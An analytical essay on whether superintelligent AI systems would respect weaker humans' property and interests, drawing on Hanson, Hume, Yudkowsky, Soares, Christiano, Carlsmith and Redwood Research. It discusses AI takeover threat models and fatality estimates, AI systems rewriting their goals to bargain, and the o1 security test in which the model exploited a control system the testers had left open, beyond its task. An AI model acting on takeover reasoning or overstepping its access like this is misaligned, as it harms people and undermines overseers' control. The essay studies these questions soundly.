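In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should worry less about what future robots want than about whether they obey the law. He compares a world of very capable robots to a country where someone might retire. A retiree has few skills to sell, and she needs her neighbours to respect her property, but not to share her values. If robots keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on what they own, even though they no longer play a central part in the world.

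On this view, people are protected because they share one law with AI systems. If AI systems took people's property because people were weak, a weaker AI system might fear being next. Later defenders add that today's strongest system may expect to be weaker than its successors. It would then have a reason to support a rule that protects less capable agents, just as young people have a reason to support protections for the old.

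This reasoning depends on how much people own. In an invented example, AI systems own 99 percent of everything and humans own 1 percent. Taking the human share would make each system about 1 percent richer. If a breakdown of the law would cost each system half its wealth, the theft would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a breakdown by less than about 2 percentage points. But if humans owned half of everything, the theft would double each system's wealth, and a breakdown would only bring it back to where it started. The law would therefore protect people better once they owned very little. At the start, when they own nearly everything, they would have to rely more on their own ability to resist.

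*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a forum post replying to Hanson, argues that AI systems wouldn't fear such a breakdown. They could share improvements, so they would all use resources about equally well and gain little efficiency by robbing each other. People can't adopt these improvements, so taking their land would produce much larger gains. Even people who copied their minds onto computers might use far more resources than an AI system to do the same work.

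This reply covers only gains in efficiency. An AI system that wants paperclips would benefit from taking land from one that wants postage stamps, even if both used the land equally well. AI systems with different goals would therefore still have reasons to rob one another and to want protection. But their ability to retaliate might protect them. If two systems respect each other's property only because each could harm the other, neither has to respect the property of people who can't harm it. The strongest version of Hanson's view therefore needs a reason why AI systems couldn't agree on a law that left people out.

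Fear of punishment also works only if the authorities catch enough offenders. Suppose an AI system could double its wealth by breaking the law but had a 40 percent chance of being caught and losing everything. On average it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth, so it would take the risk if it cared only about the average. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 50 percent to deter it. In the discussion of Hanson's post, a reader adds that fair markets have existed only where someone stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law would also have to prevent any one agent from gaining too much power.

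### Enclosure, colonial rule and independence

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* cites two historical cases in which gains in efficiency overrode property rights. Farmers took land from nomads by force instead of buying it, and English landowners enclosed the open fields and commons where villagers could graze animals or gather fuel, turning them into private farms.

From the eighteenth century, landowners enclosed commons mostly through Acts of Parliament, although the post describes enclosure as happening by force. This makes the example more troubling for Hanson, because landowners could still rely on the law against one another while it took away the villagers' use of the commons. Villagers who could prove a legal right often received some land in exchange, while those who had used the commons only by custom might get nothing. As in Rubinstein and Yıldız's model, the outcome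 depended on which justifications the law accepted. People would start in a better position than these villagers because they already hold the legal titles and write the laws, but it is unclear how long AI systems would go on accepting those titles.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume doubted that any such law would last if one side were completely helpless. He imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak ever to resist them. He thought people should treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. The creatures could own things only with people's permission, because property rules would be useless to those who could take whatever they liked. If Hume is right, laws between unequal agents depend on the weaker side being able to put up some resistance, or on another strong agent wanting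 the laws kept.

Hume thought that Europeans had treated Native Americans as if they were creatures of this kind. He wrote that Europeans' superiority "tempted us to imagine" it, which suggests he thought they were mistaken. Settlers in the United States later had a working system of property law, but it treated the original inhabitants differently. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that Native American nations could occupy their land but could not sell valid title to private buyers. Once the government had acquired the land, settlers could buy and sell it among themselves. Like enclosure, this counts against the idea that a group that needs property law for itself will extend it equally to everyone.

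Hume also gives a case in which a stronger group couldn't stay united. He believed that men together had enough force to keep women in something like slavery, and that in many nations they did. But he thought women could usually "break the confederacy" through persuasion and charm, and gain a share in society's rights. He exaggerated their success, since a married woman in England in his day generally couldn't own property in her own name. Still, a group that is strong only when united can lose its advantage if some members have reason to side with outsiders. People might benefit similarly if some AI systems cared about them or needed them.

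Most colonised countries eventually became independent, as Grace and Young note, which is better evidence that a weaker side can recover. Colonised peoples organised, refused to cooperate and sometimes fought, and the colonies became more expensive to hold. Independence came too late for the many people who had wanted it but died under foreign rule.

Colonial rulers in places such as India depended on local people for labour, taxes and soldiers, so they had a lot to lose if those people stopped cooperating. In Australia and most of North America, settlers came to outnumber the original inhabitants and had little need of their labour. When those colonies became independent, the settlers took power. AI systems that could do all their own work would be more like these settlers than like the British in India.

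## What the stronger agents want

AI systems that didn't need people might still leave them much of what they had. The systems might run out of uses for more resources, which would make premise 4 (appetite) false, or they might care slightly about people, which would make premise 5 (indifference) false.

The two premises are hard to judge separately. A stronger agent that cares slightly about a weaker one will leave it a resource only if that concern outweighs whatever else the stronger agent could do with the resource. How much concern is enough therefore depends on how much else the stronger agent wants.

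### When a slight concern is enough

Suppose a strong agent has to give up 1 unit of resources to leave a weak one alone. The strong agent's other goals might have no use for more than 50 units. They might have diminishing returns, with each doubling of resources adding the same amount of value. Or every unit might be worth as much as the last. The following table is an original illustration of how much value the agent loses in each case, using the natural logarithm for diminishing returns.

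| Units the agent owns | Has enough at 50 | Diminishing returns | Every unit worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.000001 | 1 |

Now suppose the weak agent's wellbeing is worth 0.001 to the strong one. A strong agent that has enough at 50 units leaves the unit in every row. One with diminishing returns takes the unit when it owns 100 but leaves it when it owns 10,000, because the unit is then worth less to it than the weak agent's wellbeing. One that values every unit equally takes the unit in every row, and would do so however rich it became.

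A huge fortune makes a strong agent easier for weaker agents to live with only if extra wealth is worth less and less to it. Caring slightly about a cause can also mean different things. Someone might be willing to spend a billionth of whatever she owns on it, or only up to some small fixed amount. If she owned a billion galaxies, she would spend a whole galaxy on the cause in the first case, but possibly less than a single star in the second.

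On the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* and answer that it probably can't. Most agents have several goals, and if even one of those goals has no limit, the agent always wants more. A diver whose tank fails will fight for oxygen and stop thinking about it once she has enough, but she would still take a lot more money if she saw an easy way to get it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have many messy goals, which makes it more likely that at least one has no limit. They add that an AI content with a few solar systems might still ruin ours, because its work would begin on Earth.

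An agent with a single unlimited goal always wants more, but that doesn't determine how much it would sacrifice to get more. The agent in the table's middle column also wants more in every row, yet it leaves the weak agent alone once it is rich.

### Making success surer

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI system with a modest goal can have endless uses for resources. A system that only wanted to paint one car red could use extra energy to check that the car was red, and then to build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. Bostrom describes a similar agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

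Suppose such a system's chance of failure is 1 divided by the number of units it owns. With a million units, it fails one time in a million, and giving up one unit raises that chance by about one in a trillion. If it cared only about the car, it would keep the unit. But if it cared about its neighbours even a trillionth as much as about the car, it would be about as willing to give the unit up as to keep it. A system that wants certainty always has a reason to want more units, but that reason is very weak once it owns many. The wish for certainty therefore leads to the weak losing everything only if premise 5 is almost exactly true.

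Weaker agents are in more danger if they themselves pose a risk to the stronger one. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the first might prefer to kill them than watch them. A commenter on the post replied that even several superintelligent guards for every human would use far less than a trillionth of what such a system could eventually own. This reply works for a system that already controls everything, but one still struggling for control might not have the guards to spare.

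### Maximising without wanting everything

Some people have argued that any competent AI system must want as many resources as it can get. They reason that an agent whose choices nobody can exploit behaves as though it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for how good things are, and that more resources always help to raise the score.

However, a utility function can score anything, including the agent's own actions. For example, one trading program might always make the most profitable trade, while a second copies the first whenever the trade is legal and otherwise does nothing. The second program maximises a utility function that gives 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it, so it would gain nothing by bribing a judge or buying up the world's computers. Similarly, existing chess programs play far better than any human, but they choose only among legal moves and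 never try to win by breaking into an opponent's computer.

So the mathematics of maximising doesn't establish premise 4. Developers might still build systems that want a lot because these are easier to train or more useful. For example, a trading program can learn from its profits every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Yudkowsky argues in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that firms won't stop at easygoing systems. He says that if OpenAI built one that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also thinks that a lazy system might build a tireless one to serve it, because that could take the least effort.

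Yudkowsky's main evidence is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. Yudkowsky concludes that training a system to solve harder problems also trains it to try harder. He compares o1 to Stockfish, the chess program, which fights for every pawn.

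Stockfish only makes moves on the board, though, and o1 stopped once it had the text. The test shows that a general system, unlike a chess program, may go outside the bounds of its task, which is worrying in itself. The test is weaker evidence that the system's goals have no limit.

Some AI systems may want things that are easy to provide. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares these wants to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies make sure people can eat without stealing. If a system mainly wanted a high score for its work, developers could give it one, as long as they hadn't caught it undermining them.

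Suppose a system values what developers give it as much as a 99 percent chance of getting the inexpensive thing it wants most. If it is 90 percent confident that they will keep their side of the deal, it has no reason to attempt a takeover unless it thinks its chance of success is above about 89 percent. Redwood Research accepts that a far more powerful system could exceed this threshold. Satisfying a system's inexpensive wants also risks leaving it free to concentrate on its more ambitious ones. It is also difficult to find out what a system wants. In a trial of the method, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two runs it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

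### Asking for a little sunlight

Some supporters of rapid AI development believe that superintelligent systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. Yudkowsky wrote his essay mainly to answer them. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. A system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that share of its energy.

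Yudkowsky compares this with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but that is no reason to expect him to pay. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about two billion of the far larger number available. He could pay if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky argues that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

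He adds that a system that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Yudkowsky is right that a strong agent with no concern for weaker ones won't help them, however little it would lose by doing so. In the table above, a concern of zero never outweighs a loss. But his comparison makes it look less likely that an agent would care enough. Arnault would be giving away his own money, while an AI system would be taking sunlight that people already have. Many people who would ignore a stranger's request for $77 wouldn't kill her for $77. That reluctance is also a form of concern, and in humans it is much stronger than generosity. Yudkowsky doesn't try to settle in this essay whether AI systems would share it.

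### How much kindness would be enough

Soares limits his 2023 post in the same way, to an AI system that is completely indifferent. Such a system could have both the energy of the Sun and the energy in living things, so it would use up the living things as long as this yielded more energy than it took. To the objection that people haven't killed all the cows, he replies that people can't yet take a cow apart and turn it into something more useful to them, but a very capable system might be able to do this with a person.

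Christiano commented on the post that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that an AI system would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have by killing everyone, mostly by avoiding about a month's delay. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether it did so. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on preserving the environment and on honouring gods they don't believe in.

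Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, mainly because AI systems might be fighting each other or still trying to overcome human resistance. An agent at war might lose because of a few days' delay that would not matter to a secure ruler. In the table's terms, conflict makes the unit much more valuable to the stronger agent, so slight concern for weaker agents is no longer enough reason to give it up.

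The two men argued at greater length about whether AI systems would care at all, in an exchange reprinted in the LessWrong discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* Christiano defined kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. He thought humans spend more than a millionth of their resources this way. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, so he found it strange to be confident that AI systems would be a million times less kind.

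Christiano argued that any species would ask whether the AI it had built would be kind, so humans aren't just singling out one of their own quirks when they ask. He also thought that messy goals make some kindness more likely, because each additional goal is another chance for it to appear. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same messiness to produce a goal without limit. If an agent had 500 independent goals, each with a 1 percent chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be more than 99 percent. The same calculation applies to limitless goals and to cruel ones.

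One opposing argument did impress Christiano. Evolution shaped human kindness when humans weren't very clever, but developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more intelligent. If kindness made a system perform worse in training, further training might eventually remove that kindness.

Soares's main objection was that there are many ways to care about weak agents, and few would suit people. For example, a system might grant every wish exactly as stated, so that only the most careful people survived their own wishes. It is unclear what such a system should do for a baby. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that humans who met a young alien civilisation would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship than to give it what it wanted. Christiano replied that people who try to help someone and find that she hates it usually try something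 else. Soares then came to think it slightly more likely that an AI system would keep people alive but change them in ways it preferred.

Since writing their book, Yudkowsky and Soares have given a similar answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They accept that people can care slightly about almost anything, but doubt that AI systems will pick up preferences from every idea in their training data. They call caring about humans in the right way "a narrow target".

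Christiano makes a good case against near certainty that AI systems would be indifferent, but the kindness of a single species is weak evidence that they would be kind. Soares's objection matters more to whether people's preferences are met than to whether they survive, because a system could keep everyone alive while remaking their lives to suit its own idea of a good human, and so give them little of what they wanted.

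A reply in the LessWrong discussion adds that human kindness depends on who counts as part of the group and on how much people must give up to be kind. Its example is killing a dog for meat when one's children face starvation. Most people who love dogs would probably do it to save even one child. Competition between AI systems might similarly weaken a slight concern for humans, even if every system started with some.

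Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* weighs these considerations together. It estimates that keeping people alive would delay an AI system's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce its eventual resources by less than a billionth. It gives about an 85 percent chance that the system would have at least a slight motive to do so, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. The system might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, be racing against others, or never get round to such a minor aim. If AI systems take over, Redwood Research expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent.

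These are admittedly guesses, and a reader who accepted most of the reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. They also cover only survival. Redwood Research notes that a system only slightly motivated to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving Earth.

### Hume's creatures and real animals

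Hume argues in his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* that rules of property are useful only when things are scarce and the people who want them are roughly equal in power. Nobody divides up the air, because there is enough for everyone. If stronger agents were satisfied, weaker ones wouldn't need rules to protect them.

Hume imagined weak rational creatures who have things that stronger people want. He thought people would owe these creatures kindness but not justice, and he called people's "compassion and kindness the only check" on what they might do to them. He added that people already stand in this relation to animals, whose treatment is therefore evidence of how well the check has worked.

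In *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Greenspoon and colleagues estimate how much the world's mammals weigh in total:

| Mammals | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Domesticated, mostly cattle | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild, in the sea | 40 |
| Wild, on land | 20 |

Measured by total weight, weaker species do best when humans have a use for them. Domesticated mammals outweigh wild land mammals by about thirty to one, and dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. In *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimate that poultry weigh about three times as much as all wild birds.

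Being useful to people has made chickens extremely numerous but has left one of their strongest preferences unmet. People kill more than 70 billion chickens for meat each year, mostly at about six weeks old, though chickens can live for several years. Laying hens live longer, but many spend their lives in cages without a nest. Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The value of environmental resources to domestic hens*, found that hens about to lay an egg worked at least as hard to reach a nest as they did to reach food after four hours without any. Hens lay eggs whether or not they have a nest, so farmers can get the eggs they need without providing one.

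Concern for hens has improved their lives a little where doing so was cheap. The European Union has banned cages without nests since 2012, which raised the cost of eggs but didn't stop people from eating them. People care much more about pets, and many dogs get better food and medical care than poor people do. But people also bred bulldogs to have flat faces because they liked the look, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe. This is a precedent for Soares's worry about an AI system that loves its own version of humanity.

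The fate of most wild animals depends heavily on what people would have to give up to spare them. Commercial whalers nearly wiped out humpback whales, but most humpback populations have recovered since countries stopped hunting them. By then people had cheaper substitutes for whale oil, so they gave up very little by sparing the whales. They would have to give up much more to spare chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chimpanzees remain endangered because they, like orangutans, live in forests that people want for other things.

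People also protect animals that they need but don't love. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of bees. Bees sometimes sting, and people could wipe them out if they thought it worth the trouble, but people protect them because crops need pollinating. However, this protection extends only as far as the need. A farmer can hire honeybees for a few weeks and neglect the wild bees nearby.

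### "Through a stronger agent's goals"

According to the argument, a weaker agent gets what it wants only by chance or through a stronger agent's goals. Animals get what they want from people in several ways, and it is unclear how many of these should count as working through people's goals.

| What the animal relies on | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | A dog whose owner loves it | The owner stops caring |
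| Need | Honeybees that pollinate an orchard | Someone finds a cheaper way to pollinate |
| Permission | Sparrows that nest in a garden hedge | The gardener wants the space |

If the phrase covers all of these, the conclusion is nearly true by definition, because an agent that can stop anything with negligible effort has permitted whatever it doesn't stop. The conclusion would then hold whether the weak got nothing or everything they wanted, so it couldn't support a prediction that humans will lose out.

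Stronger agents can help meet weaker agents' preferences without caring about them. If Maria buys Tom's candles because they save her time, he gets more bread whether or not she cares about him. Farmers likewise protect honeybees because they benefit from them.

The definition at the start of this report falls between these two. It counts care, need and acting on the weaker agent's behalf, but not mere permission. By that definition, the sparrows are a counterexample. Nobody loves or needs them, and they don't have a nest by chance, since they picked the hedge and built the nest themselves. A defender of the argument has to say that such cases won't last because the gardener will eventually want the space. That may well be true of a gardener who always wants more, but it is premise 4 again. On this reading the conclusion depends on premise 4, so it can't be used to support that premise.

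Weaker agents can also get much of what they want for as long as a stronger agent permits it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, observes that people live within the laws of physics without feeling that physics overrides their choices. A superintelligence that controlled everything could similarly leave people free to make their own decisions, within whatever resources it allowed them. Someone who mainly wanted a quiet life might get all of it, but someone who wanted not to depend on another's permission would not get that.

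A weaker agent can gain some power when a stronger one needs it. A nurse who learns a skill that her hospital badly needs can ask for higher pay and leave if she doesn't get it. The raise comes through a stronger agent's goals, so the conclusion is true of her, but she also got it by training and being willing to leave. A caged hen doesn't gain this power by laying more eggs, because it can't ask for a nest or leave.

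## When stronger agents act for weaker ones

A defendant who knows no law can still win in court if he hires a good lawyer, because someone more capable is then working for the verdict he wants. If AI systems worked for people in this way, people could do well even if AI systems were better than them at everything. Premise 5 (indifference) would be false, because stronger agents would have the goal of getting people what they want.

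Whether humans can compete is therefore a separate question from whether human goals can. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a parent who hires a security guard to protect her children while they sleep. The guard does the work in service of the parent's values. Carlsmith is confident that human workers will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything, including jobs that people hope will stay human, such as priest and poet. Human goals could still do well if the AI systems pursuing them could compete with AI systems pursuing other goals.

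### The strategy-stealing assumption

Suppose AI systems with goals of their own control 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. We can divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI systems have. If every group is as good as the AI systems at turning resources into lasting influence, there are a hundred equal competitors. Each can expect 1 percent of the total influence, so humans together can expect 99 percent. Christiano credits this argument to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor.

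The 99 percent is an average. If one competitor eventually takes everything, there is a 99 percent chance that the winner is a human group, but in that case the other 98 human groups get nothing.

The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-term future, a similarly sized group of humans has a counterpart that would gain them about as much influence. He means flexible influence, which people can use however they later decide, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could use it instead, without having to watch the opponent and copy the moves.

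The assumption is most plausible for making money. An AI system acting for a person can make the same investments as one acting for itself, and pay the profits to that person. Some other strategies work better for the larger side. For example, a majority can copy a minority that does business only with those who share its values, and will have more partners to choose from, but a minority couldn't copy a majority that did this. Humans can therefore rely on the assumption more safely while they still control most resources.

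### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He concludes that it isn't strictly true but is close enough to use as a starting point. A reader who reviewed his essay thought the same list showed the assumption was mostly false.

Christiano worries most that people might be unable to give AI systems the goals they want. If every powerful AI system's goal were to make paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. Human goals may also be harder to specify than an AI system's own. A system can count paperclips, but a person may need years to work out what kind of life she wants, and her AI system has to keep her options open in the meantime. The human groups also need equally good AI systems, and people with weaker AI negotiators have already got worse prices.

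People also have to stay alive. An AI system that wants only paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people couldn't threaten it with one in return. They might be able to threaten it in other ways, since it would depend on power stations and computers. An AI system that does whatever a particular person wants is also vulnerable because a rival can change what she wants. She could protect herself by cutting off nearly all contact with other people, but few would accept that.

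Bargaining could favor whoever cares least about destruction. In one of Christiano's examples, agents with 1 percent of the influence threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The agents with the other 99 percent can't make the same threat, because they want to protect the world.

People could also lose influence because they want to enjoy some of their resources now and think carefully about how to use the rest, while an AI system might put everything into gaining influence. If humans hold 99 percent of resources but invest only a tenth of them, that is 9.9 percent of the total against the AI system's 1 percent, so the AI system's share of influence rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Christiano expects this to be a one-time loss, which a human majority could recover by taxing savers.

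The loss happens only once only if people reinvest everything that the tenth earns. If they keep spending part of it, their holdings grow more slowly than the AI system's, which eventually overtake them even from a 1 percent start. Human goals would then lose out because people spent some of their wealth, even though their AI systems invested just as well.

Another reader of Christiano's essay objected that copying is no use in a gunfight. If two gunmen are equally fast and one fires before the other realizes that shooting first wins, the other dies before he can copy the strategy. A defender answered that the assumption concerns the strategies each side has from the start, so either gunman could have fired first. That is correct, but it doesn't help people who don't know they have an enemy. And few human groups would want to use a strategy of killing everyone else, even if they had one.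 The symmetry argument is therefore much more convincing when influence builds up gradually than when a small side can win with one attack. Christiano adds that people wouldn't have to rely on imitation, since a large majority could often stop a dangerous minority.

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that an AI system that respects its user's wishes could keep up with one that plans freely for the distant future. He compared the user to a chess player facing a superhuman program. The player may see that her opponent keeps getting better positions, but she can't do anything about it unless she lets a program of her own choose all her moves. Christiano replied that the user could ask her AI system for this sort of help, by telling it to gain whatever resources would be useful later and to leave her in control of them.

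Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on two different ideas of what the user wants. An AI system that helps with narrow requests, such as arranging a meeting, may be safe but uncompetitive, while one that pursues influence for decades may be competitive, but its user can't follow what it is doing. Christiano answered that he had meant the broader idea throughout, and that narrow requests were only a step in training. This clears up the confusion, but the user still depends on a system whose plans she can't follow.

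### Values that have an advantage

Carlsmith supposes that developers have solved this problem and can make an AI system pursue any goal equally well. Even then, agents with certain goals might still win because of what those goals are. He distinguishes this from ordinary wasteful competition, such as two powers racing to settle other galaxies, who might burn resources that both would prefer to keep. Both powers would welcome an agreement to slow down, but an agent that values burning resources for its own sake has no reason to agree.

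Carlsmith uses the name "locusts", which he came to regret, for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. When locusts reach a galaxy, they burn it to get to the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wants to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, will not burn it all.

How much the locusts gain by expanding faster depends on what it takes to hold territory. Suppose burning galaxies lets them expand 1 percent faster than everyone else. If the two sides set off in different directions and can defend whatever they reach, the locusts end up with about 3 percent more space, because volume grows with the cube of distance. If both head for the same galaxies and the first to arrive keeps them, the locusts get them all. Some people have told Carlsmith they are confident that defenders would have the advantage in space, but he is less sure.

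Other advantages are more familiar. An agent willing to lie or make others suffer has options that a decent agent rules out. One that doesn't mind if its successors have different goals can save the effort of controlling them. One that never checks whether it is making a mistake can act sooner. Some values may also be easier to persuade people to adopt, whatever their merits.

Carlsmith admits that he can invent a rival with some advantage over almost any set of values, but somebody has to build that rival before it can win. He also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. So the possibility of a rival with an advantage doesn't establish that human goals will lose to it.

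If such a rival did seem likely, people would have to stop anyone from creating it, or stop it from growing. Carlsmith thinks this might require limits on settling space, reproduction, military power and new technology. Somebody would have to enforce the limits everywhere, for as long as the danger lasted, and prevent the same competition from starting among the enforcers. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A power able to do all this might become a tyranny or halt progress. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal.

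He also considers whether a world of locusts would be as bad as it sounds. The locusts would need to be intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and perhaps any intelligent mind that understands itself is conscious. They might cooperate because cooperation is useful. But usefulness is a weaker explanation for kindness to those with nothing to offer, which is the kind weaker agents would need.

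### Whether competition goes on shaping values

Carlsmith's concern, like Hendrycks's argument about selection, assumes that competition will continue to favor some goals over others. A patient agent may be able to prevent this by acting as the fiercest competitor would and using its gains for its own goals later. If every agent did so, goals would stop affecting who won, and whichever goals had the most influence at that point could keep it.

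For this to work, an agent has to be sure that its future versions and copies will still share its goals, and checking them takes resources. An agent that is happy with any successors that prosper doesn't have to check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two families of AI systems start out the same size. The first serves human goals and checks every new version to prevent drift, but it grows by only 9 percent per generation. The second doesn't check and grows by 10 percent, but one in a hundred of its members drifts to some other goal each generation. After a hundred generations, the second family is about two and a half times as large as the first. Only 37 percent of its members still have its original goal, so slightly fewer systems have that goal than serve human goals. But only 29 percent of all the systems now serve human goals, down from half.

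Carelessness is therefore not always a good way to spread a *particular* goal. If one member in two hundred drifted, instead of one in a hundred, the careless family's original goal would spread faster than the human one. Competition favors checking successors only while the checks prevent more loss than they cause, so some drift may remain in every surviving family.

Software might let the checks take very few resources, because an AI system can make an exact copy of itself. But an exact copy is no better than the original, and a system needs improved successors to keep up with its rivals. A single dominant agent could also end the competition, although its own parts might keep competing with one another. Selection also needs variety, but training a leading AI model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, and they tend to build new models by modifying methods they have used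 before. Goals might then depend more on those companies' choices than on selection among a vast number of different systems.

In a 2020 paper, the economist James Miller and his co-authors argue that competition can change goals more directly, because an AI system might rewrite its own goals to get better treatment from others. A system that wants paperclips should adopt a new goal only if doing so would produce more paperclips, which could happen if others can see its goals and respond to the change. Suppose two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly hates getting less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. But if both hate getting less than $80, they won't agree on a split, and neither gets anything.

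Miller and his co-authors then imagine an extreme case in which many AI systems with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, and any system slightly less competitive than its neighbors dies. Each system divides its concern between its original goal and whatever goals make it attractive as an ally or frightening as an enemy. A system that gives a little more weight to these other goals gets more resources, so the others have to follow. Unless they agree to stop, they give up nearly everything they originally wanted and may end up with almost the same goals, all suited to survival.

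If some of these systems had begun by serving people, their concern for people would shrink along with everything else. It might not disappear, because a system could refuse any change that made things worse by its original goal, and allies might each adopt a little of what the others cared about. Miller and his co-authors also describe convergence only as a possibility. Competition might, for example, keep both aggressive and passive systems if the aggressive ones did well among passive ones but badly among each other.

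The result from Miller and his co-authors depends on very demanding conditions. In Tilman's model, plant species that are worse in direct competition can survive indefinitely by spreading faster. It is also hard to assume both that AI systems fail to cooperate and that they can see one another's goals, since agreements are easier to keep when everyone can see who is breaking them. Miller and his co-authors recognize this, but point out that a system might show a change of goals to one neighbor and hide it from the rest. Their result is a good reason not to assume that goals will stay fixed, but it is weaker evidence that AI systems will all come to have the same goals.

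### When competition among the strong serves the weak

Competition can also make AI systems more useful to people whose goals they don't share. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) model a user who has to choose an action without knowing some of the relevant facts. Several AI systems have more information than she does, but none shares her preferences exactly. The provider of each system first commits to a rule for how it will converse, much as a company fixes a model before releasing it. The user sees the rules, talks to every system, works out what their answers imply, and then acts. Each system's utility depends on what she does, whether or not she follows its advice.

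The main condition is that some weighted average of the AI systems' utilities is close to the user's own. Let u(a, y) be how good action a is for her when the facts are y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be how good it is for system i. There have to be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the facts

| w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

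Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned system could teach the user her best action, she does almost as well without that system. In any equilibrium, where no system could do better by changing only its own rule, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with the aligned system.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's objective combines her patients' recovery with a bias toward its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three drugs, each with a sponsored system that overvalues it by 0.3. Averaging the three systems' valuations adds 0.1 to every drug, which doesn't affect the choice between them, so the condition holds exactly, with ε equal to 0. If the third company has no AI system, the average adds 0.15 to each of the other two drugs and nothing to the third. ε is then 0.075, and the doctor could lose up to 0.15.

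A courtroom example in the same paper involves only two AI systems. A judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. When she convicts, the prosecutor's system gets the same payoff as she does and the defence's system gets nothing. When she acquits, this is reversed, so the two systems' payoffs always add up to hers. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and she acquits when the evidence is evenly balanced.

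Suppose each system plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor's system reveals nothing, because a judge who learns nothing will convict. The defence's system declares all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones innocent. When it says "innocent", it is right exactly half the time, so the judge acquits. The systems' payoffs in the table follow from the same figures.

| What the systems do | Prosecutor's system | Defence's system | Judge |
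|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Either one reveals the truth | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

The judge gets 1.67, no more than she would get by convicting everybody without a hearing. But once the prosecutor's system takes its opponent into account, it can double its own payoff by revealing the truth. The general proof is similar. If the judge gets less than 2, the two systems together also get less than 2, so at least one of them is doing worse than it would if she knew everything, and it can do better by telling her.

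This protection requires the two systems' interests to differ in ways that balance out, so the judge would lose it if the defence had no AI system. Neither system has to care about justice. Collina and colleagues also study a user who tests all the systems and then deals only with the best one. Her result is again within 2ε of what an aligned system would achieve, even if no conversation could teach her the best action.

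### What the experiments tested

Whether a good weighted average exists in practice is partly an empirical question. Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios while following instructions to judge like an ordinary person, and used its scores to represent the user's values. They then collected scores using 100 reworded versions of the instructions, as imperfect attempts to capture the same values. The best weighted average of these scores had about 52 percent less squared error than the scores from the best single version.

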